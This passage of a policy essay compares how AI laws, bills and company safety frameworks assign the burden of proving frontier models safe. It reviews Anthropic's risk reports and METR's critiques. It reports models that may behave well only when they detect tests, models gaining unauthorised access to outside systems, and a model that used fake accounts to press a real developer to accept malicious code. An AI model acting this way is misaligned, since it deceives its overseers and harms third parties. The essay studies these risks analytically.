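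A review in Lawfare objects that they leave three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These gaps are a stronger objection to their certainty than to the treaty they propose. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could still support a treaty, if a failure would be irreversible and countries would comply with the treaty.

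The second position is that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this will happen "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute published this position in a short statement in October 2025. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Frank Wilczek, one of the four physicists who had judged Brookhaven's collider safe.

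Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions fit because, as under drug law, nobody may go ahead by default, but evidence can change that. However, a drug company can win approval with its own trials, while no AI developer could create a scientific consensus alone.

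Public buy-in requires consent, which evidence of safety may not produce. In almost all of the 20 countries where the Pew Research Center asked about genetically modified food, more people called it unsafe than safe, despite decades of reassuring studies. In an American poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of people wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because people can want regulation without objecting to superintelligence itself.

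In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics make the same mistake of expecting superintelligence to overcome everything that normally slows change, such as regulation, professional habits and clinical trials. Other people recognise these obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. They expect AI to improve quickly and strong models to remain widely available, so their plan centres on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

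Requiring one company to prove its model safe protects people less than it seems to if strong models will be available whatever that company does. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people more time, but they object to defending the status quo for its own sake, and cite resistance to driverless cars as an example. In medicine, where trials may delay new drugs, they ask whether the trials could be made faster. Better and cheaper safety tests for AI would likewise reduce the burden of requiring developers to pass them.

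Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about whether society would have time to recover from a serious failure. That depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research and speed up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues asked frontier agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with each generation of models, which is sensible because a failure by this year's agents is weak evidence of how next year's will perform.

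### Comparing AI with drugs and aircraft

People who want AI developers to bear the burden of proof often call for "an FDA for AI" or point to the safety record of airliners. According to Carpenter and Ezell, approval works for drugs because officials can identify the product and its maker, measure the main risks, and find out when someone develops or tests a drug. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions, though Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and rules could close some of the gaps.

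The FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses, and the FAA certifies an airliner to carry passengers under stated conditions. A frontier model can write poetry, software and laboratory instructions, so nobody can test it for every use. A regulator could instead ask about particular harms, such as whether the model helps people to make a pathogen or break into a power grid. This makes the task manageable but misses harms that nobody has listed. Drug regulators know from long experience that medicines often damage the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of such established warning signs for AI one of the two greatest obstacles to approving it, along with enforcement.

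A drug that fails its trials is usually shelved and harms nobody, but an AI model can be dangerous before release, because thieves might copy it or its own developer might give it control of important computers. Requiring approval only before sale would be too late to prevent either danger. Drug law offers a partial remedy, since a company needs the FDA's permission before it first tests a new drug on people. AI developers could similarly need permission before a large training run and again before using the model internally. Before training there is no model to test, so the developer could show only its security, its plans and its results from smaller models.

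Frequent updates make it hard to say what the regulator has approved. A pill contains the same molecule every year, so doctors can pool results from thousands of patients. An AI developer may change its model every week. If each version needed a 180-day review, about 26 versions would be under review at once. Customers also alter models by training them on new examples or connecting them to new tools. Aviation has a procedure for approving changes to an existing design, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a seemingly small change can introduce a fatal fault. An AI regulator would have to decide in advance which changes require new tests.

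Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and drug companies can recall a bad batch. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that customers reach only through its servers. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can copy them and the company can no longer withdraw the model. People with a copy can often remove the model's safeguards. A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore have to show first that the model is safe without those safeguards.

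Deliberate misuse also undermines the statistics. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks because nobody is trying to make it stick, whereas malicious users search for ways to make an AI model fail. A model that refuses 10,000 dangerous requests chosen at random probably has a low failure rate on such requests, but an attacker needs only one wording that works and can post it online for others to use. Doctors and pharmacists restrict access to dangerous drugs, but most AI users face no such gatekeeper.

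In red-teaming, testers imitate attackers. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests regulators use to check whether a bank would survive a crisis. Such tests cover only the crises that someone has imagined, and those before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in American house prices. Unlike a bank's balance sheet or a drug, an AI model may also learn in training to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

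The table shows how the main norms from drugs and aviation fare.

| Norm | For frontier AI | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| The maker pays for the tests and supplies the results | Carries over | Records of every test, including failures |
| An independent body can refuse permission | Carries over | Reviewers with access to the model and the staff to use it |
| The maker reports harm after release | Carries over | Reports from customers as well as the developer |
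| Approval covers a stated use | Needs changing | Limits on stated harms |
| Approval comes before sale | Needs changing | Earlier checks on training and internal use |
| A new version needs new approval | Needs changing | A list of changes that call for new tests |
| Random trials reveal the failure rate | Fails for deliberate misuse | Repeated attacks by skilled testers |
| A recall limits the damage | Fails once weights are public | Stronger evidence before publication |

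American drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. It began in 1906, when Congress let officials act against bad medicines already on sale, decades before the laws of 1938 and 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop in the same way, with officials learning what to measure from registration and reporting rules before they gain the power to refuse approval. They also acknowledge a weakness in this plan, since the United States could learn from poisonous medicines because it survived them, while the worst harms from AI might leave nobody able to pass new laws.

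## Who must show what under AI laws and bills

Carpenter and Ezell propose that officials begin with registration and reporting and gain the power to refuse approval later. What legislators have done so far is close to this plan. As of early December 2026, the European Union and California have laws on frontier AI in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January. All four require developers to assess dangers and disclose what they find, but none makes developers wait for an authority's approval before releasing a model. Members of the US Congress have now proposed requiring such approval, and some observers think the federal government already requires it informally.

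### Europe lets developers judge their own risks

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", meaning they could do large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Article 52 puts the burden of persuasion on the developer. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the strict duties apply.

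Those duties, in force since August 2, 2025, are to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. A company that signs the code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it judges that the model meets them. It must send its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale, but need not wait for an answer. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

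The developer therefore has to persuade only itself that its AI is safe before release. It has a burden of production to the Commission, meaning it must provide evidence, much as a company must when it registers a chemical in Europe.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model after its release, demand safeguards, restrict sales or order a recall. To demand safeguards based on its own evaluation, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. That is less than proof that the model is dangerous, but officials have to supply the evidence, and the model stays on sale while they gather it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

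### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in California

California nearly adopted a stricter rule in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Until August, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. After objections from Anthropic and others, legislators replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk.

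If a developer runs every test that experts know of and still can't tell whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, it can hardly give reasonable assurance, so the old wording would have required it to withhold the model. Under the new wording, it could release the model and argue that it had done everything a careful company would do. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, where the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless. The amendment thus shifted most of the disadvantage of inconclusive evidence from the developer to the state.

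The change was defensible because courts have applied reasonable care for generations, whereas nobody could say how much testing would amount to reasonable assurance about a frontier model. The final text also still barred release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the same amendments prevented the state's attorney general from seeking fines until harm had occurred or was imminent, which is late if the harm is irreversible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

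### Three state laws that require disclosure

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Since January 1, 2026, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

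A developer can comply with SB 53 while releasing a model it considers risky, if its own framework allows this and it reports honestly. To win a fine, the attorney general must prove that the company broke one of the law's duties, for example by ignoring its framework or making a false statement about the danger. The law benefits the public by making voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to owe these duties.

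New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines will reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

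Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor can catch a company that misreports its own work, which a state official cannot do by reading a published framework. Still, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them requires the state's consent before release.

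The definitions also limit what a developer has to examine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. In California the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped criminals commit 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, the $2 billion loss would not count as catastrophic.

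### A "morally binding" accord

At federal level, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on September 29, 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
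- an internal team that confirms the controls work and that someone fixes the faults they reveal;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently;
- a committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of these people.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

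A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. The leaders have commissioned a study of AI risks and are building a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting.

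On December 3 the White House published the companies' first deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

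Under the accord, a company has to satisfy an auditor it hired and a committee of its own board. The auditor checks whether the controls work, so a company with excellent monitoring could pass even if nobody outside it had judged the model's remaining risk acceptable. A company that fails can keep selling the model, though it would have to explain itself to a government that has other ways to pressure it.

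### Whether a release needs Washington's agreement

Those other means have already affected several releases. Federal reviews are formally based on an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order set up a voluntary framework for national security assessments of frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. Officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Because the order excludes licensing, a developer that has allowed the inspection may in principle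 release the model whatever officials found.

In practice, officials have inspected models and also intervened in access to them. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways round their safeguards. Anthropic shut the models down in response. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that later that month the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access one customer at a time. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, and that a White House official replied that it does not give approvals for releases.

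Outside observers have questioned whether the framework is really voluntary. In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear which models the framework would cover and whether companies could decline. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*, listed its coverage among the things outsiders did not know. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

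That description is right about some models but too broad as a general rule. The government has controlled who could use particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and an export licence has legal force. But no published rule requires federal agreement for every frontier release, and the order that created the framework states the opposite. Most likely, a developer of one of the most capable American models needs the federal government's agreement if officials take an interest in the model. The developer could refuse a request, but it would know how an export order had affected Anthropic.

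Outsiders cannot tell what a developer must show under this arrangement, or how strong the evidence must be. In the OpenAI case, customers were not to receive the model without government approval. Licensing systems have the same default, but this arrangement lacks published criteria like those that drug companies have.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues counted three serious proposals for frontier AI in Congress as of December 4, 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what happens if the government does not act.

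**MONITOR** is the only one of these measures that would require a regulator's approval before every release of an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on December 3. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Delay or doubt at the regulator would keep a model off the market, as it has for American drugs since 1962.

The **SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before either internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government standards. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous but would have no general duty to approve each release. The developer would therefore have to meet the standards,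 but the government would have to act to stop a model that met them and still looked dangerous.

The draft also includes an emergency power, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reserves for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That limit is sensible for a power to halt a business overnight, but it puts a heavy burden on officials when a danger is serious but slow to develop.

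SAFE would regulate earlier stages of development than the other bills. The regulator could make companies set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If courts read that as liability without fault, a victim would have to prove what the model did and what harm followed, but not that the company was careless. Most of the bill's requirements would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not have to meet them until the middle of 2028.

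**FRONTIER**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prescribes the least. It relies on independent verification organisations, as MONITOR does, but sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer would have to submit to evaluation, and the government would then need its own grounds for blocking the model. The original version, from July 2026, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The text of that version, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk much as California does and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", so a danger that nobody had anticipated would fall outside the definition.

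MONITOR's approach appeared in Congress earlier, in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. That bill would have kept an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). More alternatives have been proposed since then.

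### The stalled Senate talks

Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a separate draft bill in the Senate. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relays a Reuters report, developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Unlike the three bills, the draft would have overridden state AI laws.

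A duty of care resembles the final wording of SB 1047. The duty governs how a company behaves, so a careful developer could meet it with a model that turned out to be dangerous. Officials could use the blocking power to stop such a model if they had enough evidence to survive a lawsuit. How much evidence they would need depends on statutory wording that the negotiators never published. The Environmental Protection Agency lost its first asbestos ban in court over such wording. The Commerce Department could defend its decisions far more easily if the statute let it act on reasonable doubts about safety than if it had to prove danger.

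On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The talks have since stalled, and one dispute is over who should run the safety tests.

### A lawsuit to stop development

People who want to halt AI development without waiting for Congress bear the burden of proof as objectors. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and ask the court to block further development of the most advanced models.

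The nonprofits have both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". California law also requires private parties who bring such claims to show that they have lost money or property themselves before a court considers the danger. An organisation can sometimes show this by pointing to resources it had to divert, but the general risk to humanity is not enough. A similar requirement of a personal stake ended the challenges to the 2024 asbestos rule.

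To show the danger, the plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, which the companies cannot easily dismiss as uninformed. The warnings may well be enough to get a judge to consider the question. They are weaker as proof that continued development is unlawful, because an executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent still thinks it will probably be avoided. A court could still find a practice unfair if its harm outweighs its benefits, and in weighing them it would consider the size of the loss as well as its probability. If the evidence is inconclusive, development continues, whereas under MONITOR the same evidence would keep the next model from release.

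### Arguments over licensing

Supporters of binding rules begin their case with companies' control of information. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the strongest models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. They argued that voluntary disclosure reveals only what companies allow. They asked for government standards and mandatory independent audits, but not for licences. Licensing would add an incentive to run more tests, an effect Carpenter and Ezell found in drug law.

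The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes the case against requiring review before release, crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The dispute over whether a review should last 14, 30 or 90 days matters to companies because they release models so often. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a 90-day review would delay each model until its successor was ready, while a 14-day review would take up about a sixth of that time. Under a strict licensing rule, if officials lacked the staff to finish on time, models would in effect be banned until the backlog cleared.

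The Cato Institute's complaint about the Anthropic case suggests that even some people who dislike regulation have a reason to prefer a statute to the current informal practice. But an informal practice is easier to drop if it proves mistaken, whereas the FDA still has the powers that a 1962 statute gave it.

People who fear AI most also have reasons to doubt licensing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A rule that applied only before public release would not have prevented an accident during testing. SAFE's checks before internal deployment would apply earlier, but they might not cover the tests themselves. A weak law could also do harm by displacing stronger action. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak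 AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

When Maloy released the SAFE outline, she made a modest case for placing a burden on developers, saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Nearly everyone in the debate could agree with that. Producing evidence of that work satisfies a burden of production, but the bills differ on whether anyone must review the evidence before the model is released.

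### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must show what | How strongly | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code, in force | The developer: that it has assessed its risks and finds them acceptable. The Commission: grounds for intervening | The developer's own criteria; for safeguards after an evaluation, a "serious and substantiated concern" | Sale continues until the Commission acts |
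| California SB 1047, before August 2024, never law | The developer: that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable assurance" | The developer should hold the model back |
| California SB 1047, final text, vetoed 2024 | The state: that the developer was careless or the risk unreasonable | The ordinary civil standard | Release goes ahead |
| California SB 53, in force | The developer: its framework and reports. The state: a violation | Honest disclosure; the ordinary civil standard for the state | Release goes ahead; fines for missing or false reports |
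| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports | As in California | Release goes ahead; fines for violations |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer: its framework and reports, with independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure, later checked by an auditor | Release goes ahead |
| Federal accord of September 2026, voluntary | The company: to its auditor and board, that its controls work | No common standard | No legal consequence |
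| Federal review in practice | The developer: enough to satisfy officials | Unpublished | For some models, restricted access or no release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The developer: that the model meets federal standards. The government: that it is unacceptably dangerous, if it wants to block it | Standards still to be written | No lawful release if the model misses the standards; otherwise release unless the government acts |
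| MONITOR Act, introduced | The developer: that the model deserves approval | The regulator's criteria | No release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The developer: the results of an outside evaluation. The government: grounds for blocking the model | No binding federal safety standard | Release unless the government acts |
| Senate draft, stalled | The developer: care in design. The government: that the model is unsafe | Undecided | Release unless the government acts |
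| Nonprofits' lawsuit, filed November 2026 | The plaintiffs: their own loss, and that development is an unfair practice | More likely than not | Development continues |

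## What AI developers offer as evidence of safety, and how reviewers judge it

The laws in force in Europe and California leave AI companies largely to decide for themselves what they have to show.

### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a company sets capability thresholds in advance, describes how it will test for them, and lists the safeguards it must apply once a model crosses one. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests a way to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds.

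Suppose 6 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 3 of 20 without it. The difference could easily be chance, but a model that raised the success rate by 40 percentage points could also produce this result. Frameworks usually require safeguards only after a test has shown the capability, so the company would need none here. If they required safeguards until a test had ruled the capability out, the company would need them in place before release. Under the usual rule, a model counts as safe until someone finds a danger, so an inconclusive test favours the developer. Wasil criticised this allocation of the burden of proof in 2023.

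Developers have sometimes accepted the stricter duty to add safeguards unless they can rule out a danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

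| Company | Capabilities named in advance | When safeguards are due | If they are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automating AI research; developing new biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic weighs the remaining danger in regular risk reports | No promise to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Before release, and during development at the most extreme level | No release, though OpenAI may relax the rule if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards |
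| Google DeepMind | Weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; speeding up AI research | Before release, and before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | No release until a body inside Google accepts the safety case |

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell short. From October 2024, however, it could lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about the dropped promise between the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin gave it as one reason he doubted the company. He also complained that a second framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law, contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei replied that Anthropic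 needed the flexibility. He argues more generally that a company has far more influence over its industry if it is at the frontier.

Amodei's defence has some force, because if only the most careful company pauses, a careless one can get ahead and increase the total risk. But the promise also made pausing the default. A company that has promised to pause unless it can show adequate safety has a burden of persuasion, even if it is the only judge. Without the promise, Anthropic still has to publish its reasoning, but there is no set consequence if the reasoning is weak.

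### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic published a long risk report on the models it had as of July 15, including some it had not released. One part of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in a trial run the year before, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It now raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests that rating on eight claims, which amount to this argument:

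1. The models are unlikely to be very good at doing damage covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, has a low expected harm.
5. If a model did misbehave, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic is less sure of this for the misalignment in step 3.
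6. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen, and it is unlikely that anyone has deliberately built a misaligned model.
7. So the risk is low.

Anthropic supports the third step with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train models to behave badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. It thinks some of this evidence makes hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several such pieces of evidence can together make it "very unlikely" if they would not all fail for the same reason. But a model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would pass the current tests, and if earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's experience with them would also be misleading.

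The company admits several of these weaknesses, namely that models may be better at covert action than it believes, that their abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also disclosed mistakes, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Agents had run without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write what the grader rewards. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these mistakes, but they weaken the fifth step, because safeguards can't prevent harm when they aren't in use.

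### What METR accepted and what it did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

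The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. In the argument above, METR relied on the first step and doubted that the third and fifth gave much support. A finding that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe no longer applies once the company builds a stronger one, whereas good evidence about safeguards or training methods might still apply to the next model.

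Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In an invented example, a reader starts out 90 per cent sure that the risk is low. The company's methods would produce a reassuring report 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low, and 70 per cent of the time if it were high. A reassuring report should then raise the reader's confidence only to about 92 per cent. If the methods would produce such a report only 5 per cent of the time when the risk was high, it should raise the reader's confidence to above 99 per cent.

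Their third reason was that, after seeing examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the fifth step.

METR had once before judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the chance of a catastrophe from models automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey with few respondents and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR instead based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field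 of research.

| What Anthropic concluded | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence or the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026: very low risk from automated research | Agreed | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| August 2026: low risk from misalignment | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| August 2026: low risk from automated research, with the threshold for extra safeguards not met | Agreed that the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

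The last row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. In the public version of its report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up at a factor just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. A news item on Webull reports that Anthropic had become less sure of its judgment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models did so well on them that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

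The estimate of 1.97 has a wide margin of error, so nobody can show whether the factor is above or below 2, and whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been met, so in practice the burden was on anyone who thought the models had crossed it.

The misalignment case shows the same thing on a larger scale. In October 2026, a neutral reader had good reason to believe that the risk had been low in July, but could not have said that Anthropic had shown it. Under a rule like the one for American drugs, an official who accepted METR's assessment would have had to refuse permission. If METR's best guess was right, that refusal would have been a false alarm that denied customers a model that did no catastrophic harm. People who want developers to bear the burden of proof have to accept some refusals like this, but they can reply that nobody could have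 told this case from a dangerous one with such weak evidence.

### Models that suspect a test

Many AI models can now detect signs that they may be undergoing a test, so a model could pass safety tests by behaving well only when it detects those signs.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caught Claude Mythos 5 misbehaving in a test where it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on, as was then standard in such tests, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)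 recounts how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested.

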